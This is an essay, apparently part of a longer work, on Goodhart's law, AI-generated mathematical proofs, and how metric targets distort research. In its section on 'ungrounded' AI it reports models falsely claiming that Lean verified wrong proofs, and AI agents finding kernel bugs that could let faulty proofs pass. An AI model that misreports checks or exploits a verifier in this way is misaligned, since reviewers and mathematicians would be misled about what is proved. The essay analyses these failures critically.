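# Goodhart's Law and AI-Generated Proofs: How More Proofs Can Mean Less Mathematical Progress

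## Proofs, understanding and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart had monetary policy in mind, but the law became pressing for mathematicians in 2025 and 2026, when artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to prove theorems quickly and in bulk. Mathematicians had long judged one another by what they proved. This was reasonable because a person who settled a hard question had usually understood something new. Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), argued that this way of judging may now mislead. If machines supply the proofs, the number of solved problems can rise while people understand little more than before.

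Whether Tao is right depends on what a proof is, and on what mathematicians want proofs for.

### Theorems, proofs and reasons

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted starting points that shows the statement holds without exception. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have grounds to believe but have not proved. An open problem is a question that nobody has settled, and many open problems ask whether a conjecture is true.

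A simple example is the claim that adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A computer could confirm the first billion sums without proving the claim, because the next one might fail. A picture of dots shows why it always holds. Enlarging a square from four dots a side to five takes four dots along the top, four down the right and one in the corner, which makes nine, the next odd number. A square with k dots a side needs k + k + 1 = 2k + 1 more, and 2k + 1 is always the next odd number. Anyone who has seen the picture knows why the sums are squares, and could probably rebuild the argument a year later.

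The fifth power of any whole number ends in the same digit as the number itself. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, so it is enough to check the numbers 0 to 9. Their fifth powers are 0, 1, 32, 243, 1,024, 3,125, 7,776, 16,807, 32,768 and 59,049, whose last digits run from 0 to 9 in order. This proof is complete, but it doesn't show why fifth powers behave this way when fourth powers do not. The reason comes from a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, which states that if p is prime, then p divides nᵖ − n. So 5 divides n⁵ − n. So does 2, because n⁵ and n are either both odd or both even. A number divisible by both 5 and 2 ends in 0, so n⁵ and n must end in the same digit. The same steps show that 14 divides n⁷ − n, whereas the table of ten powers proves only the original claim. From here on, "understanding" means people's ability to explain why a result holds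 and to use its ideas elsewhere.

### What a machine check guarantees

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. The most relevant one here is Lean. Formalization means rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language, and it is called autoformalization when an AI system does the rewriting. The steps have to be far smaller than the ones mathematicians write for each other, and the definitions have to be compatible. William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), thought the definitions were the harder part, because small choices about how to define things lead to huge numbers of interdependent choices, and making them compatible would mean rewriting old papers from scratch. The community behind Mathlib, a shared, human-curated library of formalized mathematics for Lean, has been making those choices, so that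 new formal proofs can use results already in the library.

As Tao noted, the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. A bug in the checking program could still let an error through, but people can guard against that by running several independent checkers on the same file.

The check does not establish that the formal statement is the one people meant. The mathematician Kit Yates, in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), pointed out that experts still have to compare the two. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, and subtraction on them gives 0 whenever the true answer would be below zero. A careless formal statement that contains 3 − 5 therefore uses 0 instead of −2, and a correct proof of it may not prove the intended claim. The check also does not measure how well a proof helps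 people understand the result. Lean would accept a proof of the fifth-power rule that used either Fermat's theorem or the ten cases, and would report the same success for both.

### From monetary policy to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. He meant this as a throwaway line, based on only limited observation. He later explained that people change their behaviour to meet the target, and that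 the authorities who set it want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation of the figures.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict the number of weddings in June and, more loosely, the number of births a year or so later. The correlation is real, but a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

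The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had turned Goodhart's remark into a general rule the year before. One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less and less as everyone comes to expect one. Goodhart's original remark was a wry observation about the money supply, and it described only a tendency. Strathern's version omits that qualification, so readers may take it as a certainty. How much a measure degrades when it becomes a target has to be checked case by case.

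A measure of this kind is a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for something valued but hard to observe. In mathematics, the proxy is the proof or the solved problem. People already disagreed in the 1990s about what it stands in for.

### What mathematicians produce

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn worried about speculation. Physicists were bringing unproved ideas into geometry, and some mathematicians had begun to imitate them. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label such work as incomplete and to reserve a major share of the credit for whoever supplied the rigorous proof. As a cautionary example, they complained that Thurston had never fully published his proof of a theorem about three-dimensional spaces.

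Thurston's essay was his answer, and it has become the standard statement of the view that mathematics is for people. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that those who quote it often forget he was defending his own work. Thurston proposed asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He wrote that they were not "trying to meet some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs" and that they succeed when their work lets people think more clearly and effectively about the subject. He compared the belief that they work to such a quota to the mistake of a beginner who has a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the printout is not what he wanted.

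Thurston based part of his case on how mathematical knowledge spreads. Inside a subfield, one expert can often explain the solution of a significant problem to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a talk, and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. Thurston held that the knowledge exists mainly in the minds of a community, with documents supporting it. He listed seven ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed and the best linear approximation to a function, and observed that the differences between them start to disappear once someone writes down a formal definition. In his view, even if one person could prove every theorem that lay ahead of a field, the theorems would be wasted if nobody else learned them. He had himself proved theorems so fast that others left the field. He still wanted mathematicians to take more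 care with their proofs, and he thought formalization a very worthwhile project.

The opposing view is that the product of mathematics is established truths. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, by Atiyah and colleagues, the algebraist Saunders Mac Lane wrote, "It is not mathematics until it is finally proved." Mac Lane allowed that people reach results in very different ways, but said they agree that the end product is rigorous proof. Jaffe and Quinn had a more practical argument. A reliable literature lets mathematicians build on papers without checking them again, and even a small number of serious errors would waste a great deal of everyone's time. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn added that Thurston was generalising from his own extraordinary abilities. Informal understanding may be enough to appreciate a result, but most people who want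 to apply or extend one need the written proof.

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that each side was partly right, because experts judged its ideas well but it took the details to settle the matter. Thurston cited it as a proof that experts had come to believe because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied in December 1993 that the details were still inconclusive. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the following year.

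The four-colour theorem is a contrasting case. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with the help of about 1,200 hours of computer time. Thurston was too quick to conclude that the controversy that followed had little to do with doubt about the proof and reflected a desire to understand it. Morris Hirsch, another contributor to Atiyah and colleagues' collection, went through the errors that readers had found and asked whether the theorem now counted as proved in the ordinary sense. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in a proof assistant, which answered Hirsch's question but did not provide the explanation people wanted.

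The disagreement mattered little while people did all the proving. Jaffe and Quinn themselves observed that finding a proof often yields new insights as a by-product, so people who set out to establish the truth usually gained some understanding too. But they gained it by doing the search themselves. A checked proof from a machine would meet Mac Lane's standard as soon as it appeared, but not Thurston's until people had learned something from it.

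### AI and proof by December 2026

AI systems went from competition puzzles to famous open problems in little more than a year. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) treats this result as the tipping point. In February 2026, mathematicians in a project called First Proof set ten research questions whose answers had never been online, and AI models solved more than half of them within a week, with varying amounts of human help. The project then tested models that were public by late May 2026 on ten more problems under controlled conditions, with experts as referees. Tao reported that for seven of these problems, at least one of four systems gave a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision, at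 a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that proofs of decades-old conjectures seemed to arrive every week over the summer. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859; it limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a known estimate. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most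 famous problem*, remarked that this was likely more than people had ever written by hand. The next day independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step, and two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

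### From scarcity to abundance

In his essay, published three months earlier, Tao asked readers only to suppose that AI would become good at research mathematics. He warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and the Riemann proof comes close to that description.

Tao calls the new situation proof abundance, in which proofs arrive faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. He argues that mathematicians built most of their institutions for the earlier situation, proof scarcity. Journals, prizes, hiring criteria and the rule of priority, which credits whoever proves a result first, are all based on the assumption that proofs are rare and hard to get. Under abundance, the scarce thing is digestion, the work by which a community checks, explains, simplifies and starts to use a result. Tao conceded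 that the strain is older than AI, since the literature had been growing and referees had been overworked for years, but he expects AI to make it markedly worse.

Proofs can become a worse measure of mathematical progress without progress itself slowing. Suppose, with invented figures, that mathematicians used to solve 100 problems a year and learned something of lasting use from 80 of the solutions, and that AI then raises the number of solved problems to 1,000. If people learn something from 120 of those, the count is a much poorer guide to understanding, because only 12 per cent of solutions now add to it instead of 80 per cent, but understanding grows 50 per cent faster than before. If people learn from only 40, because they are too busy checking the rest or have become discouraged, the count is also a poorer guide, and progress has halved. Since the count is 1,000 in both cases, finding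 out whether mathematics is slowing requires comparing what people have come to understand with what they would have understood without AI.

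## Why a solved problem was evidence of understanding, and how cheap proof weakens it

Counting solved problems made sense as a measure of progress when a solution usually came with a new technique, people who had learned to use it, and new questions. Mathematicians who worry about an abundance of proofs argue that AI can produce solutions without these.

### Goals that used to rise together

Tao drew up a partial list of the goals of mathematics, since he knew of no official one. Mathematicians try to solve problems, develop theories and techniques, and understand the world. They also try to sustain a community, train the next generation and let it steer the subject, add to a shared network of knowledge, and make things of lasting beauty. Tao observed that progress on any of these goals had usually meant progress on the others. For example, someone invents a technique while working on a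 hard problem. A community forms around the technique, students learn it, textbooks explain it, and eventually someone uses it in another field. Because progress on one goal usually came with progress on the rest, mathematicians could track one or two goals and leave the others unstated.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) uses a classic case from the theory of equations to show how a problem can produce a concept. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula built from roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations do have solutions of that form, but nobody knew what set them apart. Évariste Galois attached to each equation a group, a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions, and showed that a property of the group determines whether the equation can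 be solved with roots. Mathematicians now use groups in areas that have nothing to do with equations. Galois's result would add only one to a tally of solved problems, but anyone who took it as a sign of a larger advance would have been right.

Solved problems were also easier to check than the other goals. Gangloff suggests that proof became the main standard in mathematics because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood spent years supplying proofs for claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached by an intuition neither of them could fully reconstruct. Hardy thought the beauty of an idea mattered more than the rigour of its proof, but other mathematicians would not have trusted the claims without proofs. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede add, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that for most of history nobody could prove a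 new theorem without first grasping the ideas that make it true, so a proof was evidence that its author understood them.

### What the profession rewarded

Mathematicians developed unwritten rules around proof, which David Bessis called their honour code in *The fall of the theorem economy*, an April 2026 essay. Bessis had left research to found a machine-learning company. By his somewhat exaggerated account, definitions earn no points, expository work counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He traced this attitude to Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

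David Bessis used his own career as an example. In an old preprint, he introduced new definitions in Garside theory, a branch of algebra, which he considered his most original idea. Once he had the right definitions, the main theorem took only a few pages to prove, and he never submitted the preprint to a journal. He then used one of the definitions to settle a classical question in his field, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, and that result established his reputation. He called the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

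Bessis argues that the code worked because the two Davids were the same person. He calls the solution of a big conjecture a "cryptographic proof" that its author had found a new concept. In cryptography, a person can show that they hold a secret key by producing something that nobody could feasibly produce without it. A solved conjecture similarly showed that its author had a new concept, since other experts could check the solution and hardly anyone could fake it. Bessis credits the code with keeping mathematics unusually meritocratic. A hiring committee could point to a theorem instead of relying on taste or friendship.

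The software engineer Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, shows why new ideas needed a solved problem to prove their worth. He invents the "Goedecke set", which contains every natural number whose digits add up to a prime. The definition is clear, but it doesn't show whether the concept is worth studying. If somebody used Goedecke sets to settle a century-old question, that would show it was. Problems also help people find concepts. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but thinks that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought, and that mathematicians have to look for problems that require a new concept.

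Not everyone shares Bessis's view of his profession. A mathematics professor who commented on the essay had not noticed such a code among colleagues, who cared more about what a person brought to their part of the community. The professor said this might be because none of their work was on age-old conjectures. The code probably mattered most near the top of the profession, where prizes and posts depended on solving famous problems.

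### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories had won the medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, between 1978 and 2026. The declaration grew out of a week of discussion, and Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely. Almost 5,000 mathematicians had signed it by 13 September, according to Goedecke.

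The medallists described famous problems as landmarks that mathematicians use to measure how well they understand the surrounding landscape. A solution had been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other people then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The medallists objected to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, and warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also wrote that AI could speed up real understanding, and that the outcome would depend largely on the people who control it.

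These 25 people know very well what it used to take to solve a famous problem. But their warning about fertile ground is a forecast, and they gave no data for it. They also overstated how reliably a solution showed insight in the past, since it was never a certain sign.

### Exceptions before AI

The four-colour theorem is the best-known exception, since neither the original computation nor the later formal proof explained why it holds. Bessis names two more, the classification of finite simple groups and the Kepler conjecture. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and its proof was so long and scattered over the literature that few people ever mastered it. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales's proof of it relied on so much computation that he went on to seek a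 formal version.

Counting theorems can also miss important work. John McKay noticed that 196,883, a number from the study of a gigantic group called the Monster, is one less than 196,884, a number from the study of modular forms. His remark proved nothing, and the two subjects had no known connection. The suggestion that they were related seemed so absurd that people called it Moonshine. Richard Borcherds later proved the connection and won a Fields Medal for it. A count of theorems includes Borcherds's result but not McKay's observation or Bessis's definitions.

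So solved problems were an imperfect measure of understanding even before AI. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the field's economics already rewarded the residue of mathematical work as if it were the product. The errors were tolerable because proofs that gave little insight were hard to produce. Hales's project, for instance, took years. If such proofs become the easiest to produce, they can outnumber the proofs that reflect understanding.

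### How far AI is "ungrounded"

Tao gives two reasons why AI in particular should make the goals diverge. The economic reason is that investors and customers reward AI companies for achievements that are easy to demonstrate, quote and compare, such as solved problems. The technical reason is that generative AI is what Tao calls inherently "ungrounded". It optimizes for output that appears satisfactory rather than for the property the output is supposed to indicate, so it is especially likely to exploit any difference between a proxy and the goal behind it.

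The technical reason applies to a model that writes proofs in English. After the first round of First Proof in February 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Bessis, found that the models had produced an enormous amount of garbage. Some wrong solutions came with a claim that the proof checker Lean had verified them. Litt added that OpenAI could not tell which of its own solutions were correct.

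It fits much less well when a system's proofs have to pass a proof assistant such as Lean, because persuasive prose doesn't affect whether a proof passes. Such a system could still fool people by proving a subtly different statement or exploiting a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both for Alpöge's proof. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers then put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages verified an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the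 Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that altered definitions and software loopholes had both been concerns with earlier proofs of this sort.

Bugs in the checker were a real danger. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very good at finding flaws in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published two post-mortems on such flaws in August 2026. His team responded by adding more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent and that the software running it works properly. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. In December, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without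 being asked.

What people write about a formal theorem can also differ from what it proves. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* audited 26 Lean files that its own pages described as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted every file, yet thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. This is a small case, but most people will read only a summary of an AI proof, not the formal statement. Many AI proofs also have no formal version. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, and according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), only about 45 per cent came with any Lean code. Nobody had yet tested that code systematically, and a sign error had already led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

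Tao's premise therefore holds for unchecked prose, but it is wrong about correctness wherever people run the full set of tests. His conclusion still holds, because a proof checker verifies only that a statement is true, which is just one of the goals he lists. No program certifies that a proof will help people understand its subject. A system that succeeds whenever the checker accepts its output is not rewarded for producing a proof that people can learn from, although it may do so by accident.

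How much this matters depends on what people want the proof for. Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026) discusses software verification, where engineers prove that a program behaves as intended. It says that once the statement is right, the contents of the proof are irrelevant in theory and "only its existence matters". In practice, engineers also care how easily they can repair a proof after the code changes and whether the checker can process it. Goodhart's law has little effect here because the measure and the goal are nearly the same. Some of mathematics is similar. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is ...". A proof of the hypothesis makes all of them unconditional, whether or not anyone can explain that proof.

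Most mathematicians wanted more than that, and correctness is no longer the main worry among the people who know Lean best. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of formalization, as saying after the checks that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, had already accepted in October that AI was remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally, but they still thought a rushed attempt to formalize everything would more likely than not do lasting damage.

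### Four ways in which a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to confuse. A decision-maker cannot observe the goal, G, directly, and so favours whatever scores high on a measure, M. In mathematics, G is understanding and M is the number of solved problems.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise, which is everything that raises the score without raising the goal. In the simplest model, M = G + noise. Suppose a department hires the candidate who has solved the most problems. That candidate probably understands a great deal but was probably also lucky, perhaps because a known trick solved one of the problems. The department has selected for both understanding and luck, so on average the winner will understand less than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any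 inexact measure.

A short formula gives the size of the effect. Express both quantities in standardized units, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If the measure and the goal jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then

expected G = correlation × M

A correlation of 1 means that the measure tracks the goal perfectly, and 0 means that it carries no information. A candidate with a score of 2 has an expected understanding of 1.6 if the correlation is 0.8, but only 0.6 if it is 0.3. In the model with added noise, the correlation is 0.8 when the noise varies three-quarters as much as the goal, and 0.3 when it varies slightly more than three times as much. AI-generated proofs could cause such a drop, since the number of problems a person solved would then depend heavily on which models they could use and how much they could spend.

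An expected value of 0.6 is still above average. With regressional failure alone, a longer list of solved problems is still better evidence of understanding than a shorter one, though the evidence is weaker than before. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional failure as the easiest kind to beat and advises "just use Bayes", which here means discounting the score by the correct correlation. A committee that still assumes a correlation of 0.8 after the true figure has dropped to 0.3 will expect 1.6 and get 0.6. Mathematicians have no estimate of the correlation for their field, so hiring committees would have to guess.

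The mild result also depends on the noise rarely taking extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model with noise that follows a power law, in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. If the noise has a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and the very highest scorers tend to be worse than those just below them. 722 papers released at once by one laboratory is an extreme value, but it is unknown whether counts of theorems follow a power law.

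*Extremal* failure occurs when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which people had seen it work. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Proofs by people varied enormously in length, but somebody had to write every page, so at least one person could usually follow each part. In April 2026 Bessis imagined a laboratory spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing two million lines of Lean, though he did not expect exactly that to happen. The real proof came seven months later and was more than eight times as long. Alpöge said that his version in ordinary language ran to 250,000 pages, but admitted a few days later that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the true length at about 60,000 pages and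 quotes Alpöge's bet that most of it is unnecessary. At 20 pages a day, a reader would need more than eight years. Experience with human proofs is a poor guide to how much understanding to expect from such a text. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the measure's behaviour changes sharply.

In *causal* failure, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes pupils' grades. The pupils learn nothing, and the grades no longer show who has learned. When people had to understand a problem to solve it, the proof was a result of their understanding. A machine can supply the proof without improving anyone's understanding, even if nobody cheats and the proof is flawless. Of the four mechanisms, this one is closest to Tao's complaint.

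The argument requires that machines can solve problems without creating new concepts. Bessis explains how they might. One mathematician states a problem, another invents a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem. He calls the stock of such unnoticed connections the Overhang, and expects it to be gigantic. A professional has typically read a few hundred of the millions of existing papers, while a language model can train on all of them and pick up connections that no person has read enough to see. Gangloff similarly conjectures that current systems mostly recombine what they have learned, but treats this as an open empirical question.

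Goedecke is more sceptical and thinks it broadly unclear whether AI proofs lack new ideas. He notes that for three years people have said language models can't do some task, only for the models to excel at it a few months later. Finding a new connection can also be an insight in itself. Bessis once discovered that his proudest invention was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics, and he still regards that moment as the high point of his career because he saw why the two matched. A machine could use the same match as one step among millions without anyone noticing it.

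*Adversarial* failure needs a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, about British officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. If prizes went to whoever settled the most open problems, a mathematician could similarly publish a long list of easy questions and have a model answer them. This kind of failure can also happen without deceit. A company that wants publicity will choose problems with famous names, because outsiders recognise them, and will stop once it has the answer. The Fields medallists objected to roughly this conflict of aims. Bessis shares their concern but did not think the companies had done anything evil. He wrote that once the First Proof mathematicians had released their ten problems, the laboratories had to compete because none could risk being outclassed.

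### What a weaker measure leaves open

None of these four mechanisms implies less progress toward the goal. To see what a slowdown would require, we can count people's own solutions separately from those produced by a method that takes little effort. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people solve 100 problems in a year and 60 of the solutions contain a new idea. The low-effort method then adds 900 solutions, 45 of which contain a new idea. The share of solutions with a new idea falls from 60 per cent to 10.5 per cent, but the number of new ideas rises from 60 to 105.

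Someone who hears only that a problem has been solved should now be far less confident that there is an idea behind the solution. Learning how it was solved restores much of the lost information, because the chance of an idea is still 60 per cent for the old method but 5 per cent for the new one. The count became a bad measure largely because it mixed the two methods. This is a practical reason for authors to disclose their use of AI, as the Leiden Declaration recommended in June 2026.

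The example assumes that people carry on as before, but the easier method could discourage or displace them. For mathematics to slow down, that method would have to reduce the new ideas from people's own solutions from 60 a year to fewer than 15, or something would have to stop people from using the ideas that exist. Goodhart's law doesn't imply that either would happen, so the case for slower progress needs further mechanisms.

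Two of the candidates affect the use of ideas. With congestion, people may lack the time to find the 105 valuable solutions among 1,000. With opacity, a solution contains an idea, but nobody can extract it because the proof is too long or too badly organised.

Other mechanisms would reduce what people produce themselves. They may lose the incentive to work on a result once somebody else has the credit for it. Bessis saw this on a small scale after he announced a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would build a theory around it, but concluded that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so. Good problems may also run short. The Fields medallists describe famous problems as lighthouses for research, and they often choose smaller ones to develop particular skills in students. If AI solves both kinds,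 fields lose direction and students have less to practise on. Finally, there may be fewer trained people, either because students leave or because they no longer learn to do the work themselves, and it would take years for any count of ideas to reflect that loss.

Machine proofs could also help people's own work. Goedecke expects them to make it easier to find explanations that people can follow, because those who know a statement is true can look for the reason without fearing that they are wasting their time. He points to chess, where programs have beaten every human for years and leading players have learned from their style. If mathematicians respond in the same way, machine proofs would raise the number of ideas they produce themselves above 60.

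## How paper and citation targets have distorted research

Universities and funders have rewarded papers and citations for decades, long enough for researchers to study what happened to the counts and to the work behind them. In 1976, the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law concerns only the number, while Campbell's law, as this is now known, adds that the work itself may suffer. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) starts from Campbell's law.

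A number can also lose its meaning without any change in the work it measures. In Marilyn Strathern's example, an upper-second-class degree can lose its meaning even if students learn as much as before. She also argued that the British audits turned descriptions of what universities did into instructions about what they ought to do, which is closer to Campbell's worry.

### A model of laboratories that never cheat

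Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath asked whether rewarding output could damage research even if nobody tried to exploit the rewards. They simulated 100 honest labs. Labs that published more were more likely to found new labs, which copied their methods with small random changes. Methods that produced many papers therefore spread, even though no lab adopted them in order to publish more.

Each lab in the simulation has a power W, the probability that it detects a true hypothesis, and an effort e between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives. Careful work is slow, so in each round a lab starts a new study with probability

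h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Only one new hypothesis in ten is true. A false one still gives a positive result with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In a model of competing labs, journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round, one lab closes and the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs founds its replacement.

All labs began with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort fixed and let power change, the labs ended up declaring every hypothesis true. When they held power fixed and let effort change, effort collapsed. The equations explain why. For new hypotheses, they give these averages over 100 rounds:

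| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 100 |
| True results published | 5 | 8 |
| False results published | 2.8 | 60 |
| Share of published results that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers. It even publishes more true results, but readers cannot tell them from the 60 false ones.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication did not stop labs' effort from collapsing, even when a failed replication took away 100 times what the original lab had gained from the paper. The collapse was slower when half of all studies had to be replications. In a simpler version of the model, careful labs could do better on average than careless ones once replication was common, but the highest scorers were careless labs that nobody had caught. Because the top labs founded the new ones, the careful labs' higher average made little difference.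 The same could happen in any profession that gives its few good jobs to the people at the top of a ranking.

A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but not that events followed it. For evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small real effect, and this had not improved despite repeated appeals since 1962. These figures fit the idea that rewards keep poor methods in use, but they do not show the decline that the model predicts. Smaldino and McElreath also acknowledge that committees consider the quality of a person's work and the esteem of colleagues, which the model leaves out. Still, publication counts seem to have become more important in hiring. The French research agency CNRS hired evolutionary biologists with an average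 of 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

### Shorter papers and longer author lists

In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, Fire and Guestrin (2018) looked for signs of Goodhart's law in the records of more than 120 million papers. They reasoned that if researchers were optimizing their own metrics, papers should have changed in ways that raise those metrics.

The number of papers published worldwide grew from about 174,000 in 1950 to more than 7 million in 2014. Papers became shorter, while their author lists and reference lists became longer. Researchers who started in the 1950s averaged a few co-authors over the next 25 years, while those who started in the 1990s averaged more than 60. Authors cited themselves more often. Yet 72 per cent of papers had no citations five years after publication.

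These trends could have arisen because researchers split their work into more papers and shared the credit more widely, or because they moved towards problems that require large teams. Fire and Guestrin could not separate the two explanations because they had no comparison group of researchers who weren't judged by numbers. They cite a survey by Fong and Wilhite that gives more direct evidence of motive. It received over 12,000 responses from scholars in 18 disciplines and found widespread misattribution in papers and grant proposals. Most respondents disapproved of manipulating the numbers, but many felt pressure to take part. Fong and Wilhite had contacted more than 110,000 people, so those who answered may not be typical.

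Whatever the cause, a paper on a CV now usually represents a smaller share of one person's work than it did in 1950. The number of papers has therefore become a worse measure of research, but we can't tell from these trends whether science has slowed.

### What happens when a field publishes more

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) addressed that question more directly and is the closest parallel to proof abundance. Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. The papers fall into 241 subjects, and mathematics is one of the ten largest. For each subject and year, they compared the number of new papers with what researchers cited.

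One of the two mechanisms they propose is overload. Reviewers and readers with too many papers to read stop weighing each idea on its merits and instead classify new work by how it relates to papers they already know. An idea that fits nothing familiar becomes harder to publish and attracts fewer readers, so authors learn to relate their work to famous papers.

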